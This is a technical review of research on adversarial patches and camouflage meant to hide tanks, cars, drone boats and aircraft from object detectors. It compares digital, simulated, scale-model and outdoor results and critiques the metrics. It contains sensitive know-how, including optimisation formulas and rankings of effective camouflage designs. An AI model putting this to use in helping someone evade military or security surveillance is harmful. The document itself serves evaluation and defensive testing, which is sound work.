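The footage shows nine vehicles, among them a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, a pickup and an SUV. Each drives around a circle 100 m across while cameras film it from set distances. The database covers 1,000 to 5,000 m, of which van Lier and colleagues used 1,000 to 4,500 m. They trained YOLOv3 on the footage, optimised the overlay on vehicles at 1,500 m and applied it at the other distances. The results for daytime video from a mid-wave infrared camera, which records heat, were:

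| Distance | Clean mAP | mAP with overlay | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 0.86 | 0.09 | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 0.81 | 0.05 | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 0.69 | 0.15 | 78% |
| 3,000 m | 0.48 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 0.50 | 0.08 | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 0.40 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 0.10 | 0.00 | 100% |

The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% across distances, but the median of these seven figures is 90%. The perfect result at 4,500 m is the least informative, because the detector already missed nearly everything at that distance without the overlay. Optimisation clearly matters. Random noise of the same strength lowered mAP by about 1% on average, and a shuffled copy of the overlay lowered it by 16%.

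The experiment tests whether one overlay can hide vehicles of many apparent sizes. The vehicle shrinks in the picture as the distance grows, but the overlay keeps its full size and detail because it never passes through the air or the lens. A buyer should therefore not read the table as evidence about painted or printed patterns at 3 km.

The overlays also worked on vehicle types they were not optimised on. Van Lier and colleagues optimised new overlays on only the BMP-2 and the SUV, then tested them on the other seven vehicles. The overlays reduced mAP by an average of 97% for infrared by day, 87% for infrared by night and 75% for visible light. In visible light, the mAP for a BTR-70 armoured personnel carrier was still 0.41, down from 0.92.

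The evidence on orientation and position is weaker. The circling vehicles show every side to the camera, and the training software randomly flipped and shifted the pictures. But the researchers optimised the overlay on all those angles and published no separate results for each, so a failure at one angle could go unnoticed in the average. They also had no footage in rain or haze.

The overlays transferred poorly between sensors. The one optimised for daytime infrared lowered mAP by 39% on night-time infrared and 29% on visible light. The one optimised for visible light lowered it by only 7% on daytime infrared and 2% on night-time infrared. Each sensor had a separately trained YOLOv3, so these figures reflect a change of model as well as a change of camera. Either way, an attacker would need an overlay made for the particular system.

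The attacker would also need access to the camera or its video stream. Van Lier and colleagues suggest he might get it during maintenance, through a software update or through a supplier. They consider a successful attack unlikely but think its consequences would be severe. At acceptance, their result belongs with the requirements for protecting the video stream and the model file, and it is not evidence of what an enemy could achieve with a printed sheet.

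### When two measures disagree

Van Lier and colleagues tried overlays of several strengths, and how effective these looked depended heavily on the measure. With a pixel limit of 4/255, mAP fell from 0.59 to 0.39, but recall, the share of vehicles found, was 0.70 without the overlay and 0.72 with it. This overlay hid hardly any vehicles, though someone who saw only the mAP would think it had hidden many. At 6/255, mAP fell to 0.16, but the detector still found 37% of the vehicles.

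Woo and Lee's measures conflict more sharply. They optimised each pattern once with simulated weather in the training images and once without, then tested both versions in fair weather and in simulated weather. In the table, a lower mAP or a higher average objectness reduction rate (AORR) means a stronger attack.

| Pattern | Test images | mAP, trained without → with weather (%) | AORR, trained without → with weather (%) |
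|---|---|---|---|
| Roof patch | Fair | 5.98 → 4.10 | 72.59 → 53.76 |
| Roof patch | Weather | 7.07 → 6.38 | 64.09 → 54.44 |
| Three strips | Fair | 7.46 → 4.93 | 85.51 → 79.37 |
| Three strips | Weather | 9.52 → 6.57 | 78.02 → 71.80 |
| Two side strips | Fair | 10.85 → 5.54 | 67.43 → 66.46 |
| Two side strips | Weather | 13.50 → 12.28 | 62.43 → 59.36 |

Woo and Lee conclude that weather training does not help and may weaken the patch. Their AORR results support this conclusion in all six rows, but their mAP results contradict it in every row.

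AP and AORR can diverge because AP depends only on the order of the scores. If a pattern halved every score, AORR would be 50%, but AP would not change as long as the software kept all the boxes. A pattern that moved the boxes off their targets without lowering any scores would reduce AP without raising AORR. Woo and Lee prefer AORR because it tracks the score that the optimiser tries to reduce. That makes it a good measure of the optimiser, but a buyer needs the share of cars missed at the operating threshold, which Woo and Lee do not give.

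The reversal that Woo and Lee describe between digital and outdoor tests also depends on the measure. They call the three strips the strongest pattern in digital tests, whereas the roof patch did better outdoors. By mAP, though, the roof patch was stronger than the three strips in every digital comparison too. Some of the gaps are also tiny, such as 6.38% against 6.57%, and Woo and Lee report no spread over repeated runs.

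The weather results should be compared with the clean mAP in simulated weather, which is 34.15%. The roof patch trained without weather removes 89% of the detector's mAP in fair conditions and 79% in simulated weather, although the final scores are similar. For each image, the software chose one of seven effects with equal probability, including fog, rain, snow and no change. The results are averages over all seven, so a buyer cannot tell from them how the patch would perform in fog.

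### Misses that the patch did not cause

In *When appearance and motion disagree*, Reifschneider (2026) studied uncrewed surface vessels, the explosive-carrying drone boats that have attacked ships in the Black Sea and the Red Sea. He pasted patches onto their hulls in stored images and used software to simulate seven viewing effects, including glare, spray and motion blur, at up to four levels of severity. If an effect alone hid a boat from the detector, he excluded that image when calculating the patch's success rate, so that the patch wasn't credited with a miss the effect had caused.

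The rule can change a result considerably. Suppose a detector finds 35 boats in clear images, heavy spray alone hides 10 of them, and a patch hides another 5. The raw miss rate is 15/35, or 43%, but the patch's success rate under Reifschneider's rule is 5/25, or 20%. Both figures are useful to a buyer, who wants to know how often the camera will fail in spray and how much a patch adds to that failure.

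Without added viewing effects, patches hid 18% of the boats from a small YOLO11 detector and 23% from a large one when the attacker knew the model. The rates were 18% to 29% when the attacker had optimised the patch on the other YOLO11 model, and only 5% to 8% against a detector of a different design. Each rate comes from 33 to 37 images, which is too few to tell whether knowing the exact model helped. The 18%, for example, is 6 boats out of 33, which is statistically compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 34%.

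None of 420 attempts made the detector label a drone boat as a fishing or recreational boat. Those attempts reused the same few dozen images and a single method of making the patch, so they are much weaker evidence than attempts on 420 different boats would be. Reifschneider himself says they do not prove that such relabelling is impossible.

Mislabelling a boat would be a more dangerous failure than missing it. If a patch hides a boat from the camera, radar still tracks it, and a simple check can raise an alarm when no camera detection matches the track. A boat that the camera labels as a fishing boat triggers no such alarm, and an attacker can get that label by disguising the hull, without knowing anything about the model.

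Reifschneider tested a defence against disguise with a method much like image insertion. He took recorded tracks of innocent boats and replaced the last part of each with a simulated attack run. One check measured how fast a supposed recreational boat was closing on the protected site. It flagged 94% to 95% of direct runs at 15 to 20 knots that began within 4 nautical miles, while a check on speed alone flagged about 12%. The closing-speed check also flagged 27% of runs at 10 knots, but Reifschneider treats those as false alarms, because the simulated run was too slow to trigger the check and the flags came from the innocent part of the track. Together, the two checks flagged 12.3% of genuine recreational traffic, which could be a heavy burden for a busy port. He says his detection rates are not estimates of field performance.

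### Patches that give themselves away

A pattern that hides a vehicle from one detector can be easy for another to find. In *The Promises and Perils of Adversarial Camouflage*, Adam Van Etten of In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that serves the US intelligence agencies, tested this on ten published patches, including some by Adhikari and colleagues. He pasted them into satellite images at random sizes and positions and trained a second detector to find the patches. On 1,029 test images it achieved an F1 score of 0.999. F1 combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$, so the detector found almost every patch with almost no false alarms. But it had trained on the same ten patches, so the score measures how well it recognises known patterns.

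In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery* (2022), Van Etten optimised 24 new patches for buses, cars, trucks and vans in drone images, trained a patch detector on ten of them and tested it on all 24. The vehicle detector's mean F1 was 0.55 on clean images and 0.38 with the patches. The patch detector's mean F1 was 0.68, so the patches were on average easier to find than the unpatched vehicles. It averaged about 0.75 on the ten patches it had trained on and 0.64 on the other 14.

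The patch detector missed most instances of two black-and-white patches, with F1 scores of 0.13 and 0.12. One of them was also the best of all 24 at hiding vehicles, lowering the vehicle detector's F1 to 0.25. Van Etten suspects that they looked too different from the training patches, which he describes as coloured. A patch detector may well catch patterns similar to those it was trained on, but a capable opponent would look for a different one and could optimise it against the patch and vehicle detectors at once.

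Van Etten reports no random-pattern control, so his results do not show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern and how much from covering part of the vehicle. He also made 22 of the 24 patches partly transparent, which is simple in software, but a real vehicle would need a see-through film or a print matched to the paint underneath. A pasted patch also has clean edges and does not match the shadows around it. The patch detector may have learned to recognise these signs of pasting, and only a test with printed patches could rule this out.

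Van Lier and colleagues' overlay is hard to see, but it could be noticed in other ways. It adds fine detail that a lens would normally blur, which makes losslessly compressed files larger and is visible in a frequency analysis. It also suppresses every detection in the frame, and an operator might become suspicious if the system stopped reporting even ordinary traffic.

### Patterns that someone could manufacture

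An optimiser that can set every pixel freely tends to produce bright, intricate patterns that are hard to make and easy for people to notice, so several teams have restricted the changes it can make. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, use an image generator to repaint vehicles in real photographs. The generator first learns to match the vehicle to its surroundings, or to something typical of the scene, while preserving the vehicle's shape. It then learns to lower a detector's confidence. They report a drop of more than 38% in AP at an IoU of 0.5.

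However, the generator repaints each photograph separately, while a real vehicle's paint stays the same from every viewpoint and against every background. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that a vehicle matched to its immediate surroundings would need repainting whenever it moved, so they also offer the version matched to the scene. Their digital score shows that plausible changes of paint can confuse a detector, but not that a single paint scheme would do so from all sides.

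*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German institute Fraunhofer IOSB, stays closer to the way armies already make camouflage. The pattern consists of cells, each in one colour from a fixed palette such as woodland or desert. Every cell surrounds a seed point and contains the places that lie nearer to this seed than to any other. The optimiser cannot alter the colours and may only move the 256 seeds. So that it can calculate the effect of moving them, the software blends the seeds' colours $\mathbf c_i$ at each pixel $\mathbf p$:

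$$f(\mathbf p)=\sum_i w_i\,\mathbf c_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{e^{-d_i/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k/\tau}},$$

where $d_i$ is the distance from the pixel to seed $i$. With $\tau$ as small as 0.001, the nearest seed supplies nearly all the colour and most cells have sharp edges.

The researchers tested the optimised patterns on images of people and compared them with unoptimised control patterns from the same palettes. When they pasted a patch into each person's bounding box in ordinary photographs, the detector's AP was 0.45 with the controls and 0.39 to 0.42 with the optimised patterns. When they covered the clothes of computer-generated people, AP was 0.59 to 0.70 with the controls and 0.26 to 0.29 with the optimised patterns. The second test also used different images and training, so the greater coverage may not explain all of the larger drop in AP.

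The patterns also worked against other YOLO versions, reducing AP by 0.37 on average and by 0.18 to 0.51 depending on the model. Swapping one palette for another removed most of the effect. An army therefore could not simply recolour a successful woodland pattern for the desert, and colour shifts from printing, sun and shade may weaken the original. The researchers left physical tests for later and do not claim that the patterns work outdoors.

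For vehicles, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, from Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, measured what such limits cost the attacker. Instead of pasting flat patches, they rendered three-dimensional vehicles into aerial photographs from which they had removed the real ones. They optimised the surfaces with one renderer and then tested them with a second, more realistic one, Blender. The figures are EASRs, averaged over three detectors:

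| Change to the vehicle | First renderer | Blender |
|---|---|---|
| Whole surface, no limits | 95.8% | 70.0% |
| Whole surface, in blocks of about 15 cm | 94.8% | 63.8% |
| Windows and similar parts left clear | 75.8% | 44.4% |
| 15 cm blocks, five fixed colours, windows clear | 12.7% | 44.6% |
| Random pattern, 15 cm blocks, fixed colours | 3.2% | 20.2% |
| Altered body shape, original paint | 89.8% | 78.9% |

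The Blender results support only a narrower version of Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' conclusion that more practical camouflage is less effective. Leaving the windows clear weakens the attack by about 26 points, but also limiting the pattern to coarse blocks and a fixed palette causes no measurable further loss. The cheapest design, which a crew could build from stickers in five colours, is therefore about as effective as any other design in the table that lets the driver see out. It also beats the random pattern by 24 points, even though the random pattern covers the windows too. Changing the body shape works better still, but the team considers the deformation required too large to be practical.

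The detectors in these tests were trained on synthetic images and reached an AP of only 50% to 63% on real photographs, compared with more than 80% for detectors trained on real ones. A fielded system might therefore resist the camouflage better. The choice of renderer matters even more. Against the same detectors, the five-colour design has a success rate of 12.7% in one renderer and 44.6% in the other.

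## Simulated scenes and scale models

In a simulated scene, the tester chooses the camera position, light and weather, which are all fixed in a stored photograph. The tester can then move a virtual camera around a camouflaged vehicle and change one condition at a time. Most teams use CARLA, an open-source driving simulator that comes with towns, vehicles and adjustable weather and runs on Unreal Engine, which is video-game software. Rendering several thousand pictures takes only computing time, whereas an outdoor team has to wait for the weather it needs, such as fog. Several teams have also printed their patterns and stuck them on model cars 20 to 30 cm long to see whether the results carry over to real objects.

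### Optimising a texture through a renderer

In a simulator, a vehicle consists of a mesh, which describes its shape, and a texture, a flat image wrapped around the mesh like printed film around a car. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization*, set out the usual procedure. For a camera position $\varphi$, the renderer works out which point of the texture $T$ each pixel of the vehicle shows, and takes its colour from that point. This gives a picture of the vehicle alone, $I_M$. A mask $S$, which is 1 on the vehicle and 0 elsewhere, then places it over a background $I_B$ from CARLA:

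$$I(T,\varphi) = S\cdot I_M(T,\varphi) + (1-S)\cdot I_B .$$

The detector $F$ processes the combined picture, and the optimiser changes the texture to minimise a loss that falls as the detector fails to find the vehicle, whose correct label is $y$:

$$T_{\text{adv}} = \arg\min_T\; L\big(F(I(T,\varphi)),\,y\big).$$

Optimising an adversarial texture by gradient descent requires a differentiable renderer, one that can calculate how each pixel would change if the texture changed. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which cannot do this, so attackers usually optimise the texture in a separate renderer and then test it in CARLA. The pattern can therefore lose some of its effect in the move to CARLA, before anyone prints it.

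Averaging the loss over many camera positions, as in expectation over transformation, causes two problems. A distant car covers few pixels, so only scattered points of its texture receive a correction, and corrections from different angles can cancel each other. Liang and colleagues' method, which later papers call GCAC, copies each correction to neighbouring points. It also ranks the views by how badly the attack is failing, and removes from each view's correction whatever overlaps or conflicts with the corrections from higher-ranked views. These changes lowered the average precision (AP) of YOLOv3, which was used in the optimisation, from 11.75% to 2.16%. The AP of Faster R-CNN, which was not, fell from 40.95% to 14.57%.

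A good average can still hide complete failure from some angles. Lou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *R-PGA*, addressed this by practising more on difficult views. Their software divides the possible conditions into bins and keeps a running difficulty score $s_i$ for each. It then draws bin $i$ with probability

$$P(c_i)=\frac{e^{s_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where a smaller $\tau$ favours the hard bins more strongly. The result approximates minimising the worst loss instead of the average one. The gain was real but modest, since AP averaged over six detectors was 9.7% without this step and 6.8% with it. R-PGA also rebuilds the car from photographs, in a form that separates the colour of the paint from the light falling on it. Without that separation, the average AP was 12.6%.

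### Which angles and weather break a camouflage

Liang and colleagues applied GCAC and five earlier camouflages to an Audi E-Tron in CARLA. They circled it in steps of 2° at eight elevation angles, with 0° level with the car. The table gives YOLOv3's AP in per cent for the unpainted car and four of the camouflages, so a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Elevation | Unpainted | FCA | ACTIVE | RAUCA | GCAC |
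|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 97.6 | 93.4 | 65.2 | 38.7 | 12.5 |
| 10° | 99.6 | 64.1 | 36.5 | 5.0 | 2.2 |
| 20° | 99.8 | 70.2 | 37.6 | 13.3 | 0.0 |
| 30° | 96.2 | 39.8 | 19.3 | 13.8 | 0.0 |
| 45° | 85.4 | 10.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 60° | 45.3 | 3.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The four camouflages in the table were least effective at or near ground level, while the other two, DAS and DTA, were least effective at 10° and 20°. Liang and colleagues attribute the poor results at low angles to parts that the pattern does not cover, especially the tyres, which give the detector a strong cue. From higher up, the camera captures mostly painted surface.

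The unpainted car's score also falls steeply, to 45.3% at 60°. The YOLOv3 in these tests was trained on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, few of which show cars from above. A military drone's detector would have been trained on overhead images and should find the unpainted car far more often. The zeros at 60° are therefore weak evidence that the same paint would hide a car from such a detector.

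The elevation sweep also used favourable conditions. Its averages are identical to the 10 m results in the distance sweep and the sunset results in the weather sweep, so it must have used 10 m and sunset. AP under RAUCA is 13% at sunset, 16% in fog, 25% in rain, 27% at night and 30% at noon. The elevation table alone therefore makes this camouflage look about twice as effective as it is at noon. AP under GCAC stays between 2% and 5% in all five conditions.

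Distance had no consistent effect between 5 and 15 m. ACTIVE grew weaker with distance, with AP rising from 15% to 37%, while FCA was strongest at 12.5 m. Liang and colleagues point out that distance weakens both the detector and the pattern, so the outcome depends on which weakens more. These distances suit a driver-assistance camera but are far too short for a surveillance drone.

Changing one condition at a time cannot reveal harmful combinations, such as fog and a low angle together. Lou and colleagues tested every combination of six kinds of weather, four distances from 5 to 20 m, ten elevation angles from 0° to 90° and 18 directions around the car, for a total of 4,320 pictures per camouflage. However, they published only averages over at least two of these factors, so readers cannot look up the result for a particular combination.

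In the wider sweep, YOLOv3's AP was only 52.5% even on the unpainted car, while GLIP, a much larger detector, reached 93.9% under the same conditions. R-PGA, optimised against YOLOv3, cut that detector's AP to 2.3% but GLIP's only to 67.5%. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and a buyer should not assume that a newer detector would fail as badly.

### Published camouflages in thirteen settings

*ALLUDE* (Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues, 2026) introduces a system that renders the adversarial texture inside Unreal Engine, so the scene's light, rain and fog affect it. Many earlier tests pasted the texture over a plain placeholder in the finished image. The scene's light then did not fall on the texture properly, and an error of a couple of pixels in locating the placeholder could change the texture from frame to frame.

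They applied three published camouflages, a random texture and a new texture of their own to an Audi E-Tron and ran DETR on the result. None of the published camouflages was optimised against this detector, whereas the new one was. These are the AP values in per cent for ten of the thirteen settings:

| Texture | Clear noon | Dusk | Night | Light rain | Heavy rain | Light fog | Heavy fog | Flyover | Tight orbit | Wide orbit |
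|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal paint | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 89 | 94 | 100 |
| Random | 100 | 10 | 0 | 53 | 3 | 100 | 0 | 64 | 70 | 95 |
| CAMOU | 100 | 0 | 0 | 43 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 76 | 70 | 97 |
| FCA | 100 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 82 | 76 | 86 |
| RAUCA | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 59 | 49 |
| New texture | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 78 | 76 | 95 |

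Phute and colleagues emphasise that RAUCA and their own texture defeat the detector in all weathers. The results at clear noon and in light fog are more informative than the rest, because the detector still finds the randomly painted car every time in those conditions. FCA defeats the detector in light fog but not at clear noon, and CAMOU fails in both. At dusk, at night, in heavy rain and in heavy fog, the random texture does almost as well as RAUCA and the new texture, so success there is hardly evidence that optimisation helped.

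The weather results also come from a stationary camera, so each covers a single viewpoint, which is probably why most are close to 0% or 100%. When the camera moved, the new texture did no better than random paint on any of the three paths. FCA did worse than random paint in the flyover and the tight orbit. RAUCA kept a clear advantage only in the wide orbit, 20 to 30 m from the car, with 49% against 95%. For a drone that circles or passes over its target, the moving-camera results matter more than the nine weather results.

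In a separate experiment, Phute and colleagues sampled 100 of 5,400 possible combinations of object, weather, camera path, detector and optimisation method. They excluded 14 in which the detector missed the object even without an attack. The attack pushed AP below 50% in 40 of the other 86. The success rate was 78% from a fixed elevated camera and 20% in a flyover. Weather had no significant effect, but they optimised each texture for the same weather in which they tested it. Crews can't repaint a truck each time the weather changes, and this result doesn't show that one paint scheme works in all weathers.

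### Whether rankings hold from one test to another

Some of the older camouflages ranked in the same order across studies. RAUCA beat FCA in all three studies and beat ACTIVE in both studies that included it. However, RAUCA's lead over ACTIVE was 19 percentage points in Liang and colleagues' elevation sweep but less than one point when Lou and colleagues tested both against YOLOv3. In three of the four studies with new car camouflages discussed here, the team's own method came first overall. The exception is ALLUDE, where RAUCA beat the new texture whenever the camera moved.

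The studies agree even less on which conditions make a camouflage fail. In Liang and colleagues' sweep of five conditions, FCA performed worst at night, with an AP of 74%. In ALLUDE, night was among the conditions where FCA performed best, with an AP of 0%. The detectors, viewpoints and rendering all differed, so each result could be right for its own set-up. A buyer cannot conclude from them whether darkness helps or hinders this camouflage.

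### What happened on model cars

 For a physical test, Lou and colleagues printed six camouflages as stickers, applied them to a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5 and compared them with the unpainted model. They photographed it from 20 to 50 cm away, at elevations of 30° and 60° and in three levels of light, and took about 1,200 pictures for each camouflage. The table sets YOLOv3's AP on the model beside its AP in CARLA, with the reduction relative to the unpainted car:

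| Camouflage | AP in CARLA | Reduction | AP on the model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.5% | – | 91.3% | – |
| R-PGA | 2.3% | 96% | 28.4% | 69% |
| RAUCA-E2E | 11.2% | 79% | 34.5% | 62% |
| GCAC | 12.1% | 77% | 56.2% | 38% |
| GRAC | 15.2% | 71% | 62.7% | 31% |
| ACTIVE | 19.3% | 63% | 32.8% | 64% |
| DTA | 34.6% | 34% | 83.3% | 9% |

ACTIVE moves from fifth place in the simulator to second on the scale model, while GCAC loses half its effect. Lou and colleagues call RAUCA-E2E, a later version of RAUCA, the best competitor and put R-PGA's lead at 6.1 points. ACTIVE's average is slightly lower than RAUCA-E2E's, so the lead over the best competitor is 4.4 points. The table has no random-pattern control, but DTA's weak result is some evidence that wrapping a car in printed film is not enough to hide it.

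Light accounts for most of GCAC's fall. In normal light, its AP on the scale model was 23%, about the same as ACTIVE's 24%. It rose to 64% in strong light and 82% in low light, while ACTIVE's rose only to 35% and 40%. In Liang and colleagues' simulated sweep, light had hardly affected GCAC's AP. CARLA's night differs from a dim room, and the two teams used different cars, but a buyer who had relied on the simulated sweep would have expected GCAC to work in the dark.

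Liang and colleagues also tested GCAC on a 1:24 scale model of an Audi E-Tron, although in their results section they call it just "a car". They found the attack weaker than in simulation, particularly from low angles. AP fell as the camera moved away, which they attribute mainly to the detector being less accurate at longer range.

A larger model appears in Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization*. They optimised one texture against four detectors of different designs at once, printed it on matte aluminised film and applied it to a 1:18 factory-made car. They count a success when the detector's confidence in the car falls below 50%:

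| Detectors attacked | Success in CARLA | Success on the 1:18 model | Drop, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four used in the optimisation | 76.81% | 65.71% | 11.1 |
| Convolutional detectors | 82.08% | 72.76% | 9.3 |
| Transformer-based detectors | 79.99% | 70.63% | 9.4 |

Convolutional networks detect local patterns across an image, while transformers compare its parts with one another. The texture did slightly worse against the four detectors it was optimised on than against the other groups. A likely reason is that Liu and colleagues deliberately chose four that respond to different features and so are hard to fool together.

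They attribute the drop mainly to CARLA's scenes not precisely matching the places where they filmed the scale model. That is plausible, but they did not test it by rendering the real test scene. If the gap remained in that test, the printing, the film or the camera would be the likelier cause. They describe the physical conditions only as diverse angles, varying distances and different environments, and refer to earlier work for the set-up. The scale model may therefore have faced easier or harder views than the simulated car, which was tested at 5 to 40 m. This makes the 10-point drop only a rough measure of the gap between simulation and reality.

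### Patterns for aircraft on the ground

Aircraft are harder to cover than cars, so two related projects tried patterns beside or around them. Lian, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection*, introduced AP-PA, which adapts the size of a patch to each aircraft and uses all of the detector's reported boxes to improve it. They first pasted the patches into aerial images. Clean AP is 100% by definition, as in Adhikari and colleagues' tests. The results when the attacker knows the detector include these:

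| Detector | Random noise on aircraft | AP-PA on aircraft | AP-PA beside aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 94.2% | 6.3% | 20.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 81.4% | 32.9% | 30.3% |
| YOLOv5x | 96.6% | 73.9% | 62.7% |
| Swin Transformer | 89.1% | 73.6% | 57.9% |

The abstract's headline figure, a drop of up to 87.86 points, is the difference between random noise and the optimised patch on YOLOv2. Noise is a good baseline, but YOLOv2 is the weakest detector in the comparison, and the same calculation for YOLOv5x gives 23 points. Lian and colleagues omitted the noise control for patches beside the aircraft because these don't cover the target. That reasoning is unsafe, since Woo and Lee's random strips harmed detection without covering any of the car.

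Lian, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *CBA*, filled the whole area around the aircraft with the pattern. They photographed an aircraft model on a black background, cut out its outline and optimised only the pixels outside it. The aircraft stands on the pattern and needs no paint. Because the outline does not fit every type of aircraft or viewing angle, they placed the pattern, with its model aircraft, next to real aircraft in the training images and lowered the detector's scores for both.

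Both projects include physical tests described as "proportionally scaled", so these tests provide evidence about miniature scenes, not a full-size aircraft on an airfield. The phrase does not give the length of the model or the distance of the camera, and both figures are needed to convert the result into a range.

Scaling down also hides how hard such a mat would be to use. A square mat for a fighter 15 m long might measure 20 m on each side, or 400 m², but only 28 cm on each side at 1:72. At full size, a crew would have to hold it flat in the wind, keep it clean and park the aircraft on the outline.

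### What a scale model keeps and what it loses

A scale model can reproduce the number of pixels on target exactly, because that number depends on the ratio of the object's size to its distance. A 1:24 car at 50 cm spans as many pixels as a full-size car at 12 m in the same camera. Lou and colleagues' distances of 20 to 50 cm thus correspond to 4.8 to 12 m. The researchers chose these short ranges, and the method allows longer ones. To imitate a drone 122 m away, they would only have had to place the camera 5.1 m from the model.

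Printing and photographing a scale model also involves real ink, a real lens and real camera processing. A renderer doesn't fully reproduce any of these, so a model trial is stronger evidence than a rendered picture of the same scene.

Scale-model tests understate how much the air reduces a target's contrast, because the camera is much closer to the model than it would be to a real vehicle. In 10 km visibility, a full-size vehicle 3 km away keeps about 31% of its contrast. A 1:24 model appears the same size from 125 m, but keeps about 95% of its contrast in the same air. A tester could add haze in software or film through artificial fog, but would then have to show that the substitute affects the image as 3 km of air would.

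A camera 20 cm from a scale model may also be unable to keep both ends of the model in focus, while it can usually keep all of a full-size car in focus from 5 m. The blur could weaken the pattern or the detector, so the test could understate or overstate the attack's effect.

Surfaces are harder to scale. A real vehicle reflects the sky and the road, and its large panels catch glare that moves as the camera passes. A model reflects whatever is near it, and the film covering it may shine differently from vehicle paint. Wrapping the full-size vehicle also takes 576 times as much printed material as wrapping a 1:24 model, with seams, stretched sections and gaps around doors. The model lacks mud, dents, faded ink and the vibration of a running engine unless someone adds them. GCAC's results varied so much with light alone that a tester cannot treat these differences as minor.

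### Validating a simulator for this use

A simulator is useful before anyone has validated it, because it can identify conditions that deserve a test flight. Replacing flights with simulated results demands more. Whatever the formal accreditation rules require, a buyer needs to know how far the simulated miss rate differs from the real one in each set of conditions $c$:

$$e_c = m_c^{\text{sim}} - m_c^{\text{real}}.$$

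The largest error matters more than the average, which hid the failure of Yuan and Zhang's printed patches in close, oblique views.

The comparison should use the detector the buyer will field, including its camera processing and resizing. It should cover the same vehicle in normal paint, with a random pattern and with an optimised one, because a simulator can predict the wrong number of misses for any of the three. The testers should record their predictions before filming and include patterns and places that nobody used to adjust the simulator. Some patterns should also come from a different renderer, since an optimiser may exploit quirks of the one it works with. Yeghiazaryan and colleagues' five-colour design, for example, gave very different results in two renderers.

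Such a comparison takes many flights. If the true miss rate is near 50%, 100 independent views measure it to within about 10 percentage points. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they do not count as independent views. No one could film 100 views for each of the 5,400 combinations in Phute and colleagues' system. Testers could instead film the conditions in which the simulator predicts the most misses, plus a random selection of the others, because a faulty simulator would fail to predict some misses.

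The validation then covers only the range of conditions that the testers filmed. Cheng and colleagues, for example, confirmed their imaging model's predictions only up to 41 m. A buyer who wants to simulate a drone at 400 m would first need real pictures from about that distance.

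## Full-size patches and camouflage tested outdoors

A full-size outdoor trial uses a real printer, vehicle and camera, so readers don't have to extrapolate from image files or scale models. However, each observation costs far more, and published trials are small. Two teams fixed printed patches to cars, filmed them from above and reached opposite conclusions. Du and colleagues call physical attacks a realistic threat. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), a study from the US research institute RAND, found that the patches had no effect.

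### Printed patches filmed from 40 and 60 metres

Du and colleagues attacked YOLOv3, which they had retrained on 20,306 overhead images of cars. It reached an mAP of 0.50 on another 5,078 images. They filmed a side street from the tenth floor of a building, 40 m up, and used a drone at 60 m to film a car park with about 400 spaces.

They took 780 training pictures of the street and 500 of the car park, then optimised separate patches for each place. The attacker in this trial therefore knows the detector and has photographed the site from the height of the detector's camera. An army could do that for a fixed base, but a moving truck would carry its patch into places its designer had never photographed. The team did not film either site's patches at the other site.

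The patches were either a sheet of A0 paper on the car's roof or three strips on the ground, which a driver could park between without altering the car. The team filmed a grey, a white and a blue car at 25 frames per second. In the car park, the vehicles stood too close together for strips, so the team used only the roof sheet there.

The digital tests measured the average objectness reduction rate (AORR) and the outdoor tests the objectness score ratio (OSR). A rough conversion makes them comparable:

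$$OSR_{\text{implied}} \approx 1 - AORR.$$

The two sides are equal if every car has the same score without the patch. The approximation is reasonable here because the digital tests included only cars that scored at least 0.5 on clean images. In the street, the roof patch reduced digital scores by 0.712, which implies a ratio of 0.288. The strips reduced them by 0.814, which implies 0.186. A lower ratio means a stronger attack:

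| Place and car | Pattern | Light | Car | Ratio outdoors | Implied by digital test | Implied for a random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street, grey | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.343 | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.251 | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, grey | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.255 | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, grey | Strips | Sun | Parked | 0.429 | 0.186 | 0.780 |
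| Street, white | Roof | Sun and shade | Moving | 0.286 | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, white | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.285 | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, white | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.197 | 0.288 | 0.710 |
| Street, white | Strips | Sun | Parked | 0.748 | 0.186 | 0.780 |
| Car park, grey | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.509 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
| Car park, blue | Roof | Shade | Parked | 0.208 | 0.122 | 0.487 |
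| Car park, white | Roof | Sun | Parked | 0.746 | 0.122 | 0.487 |

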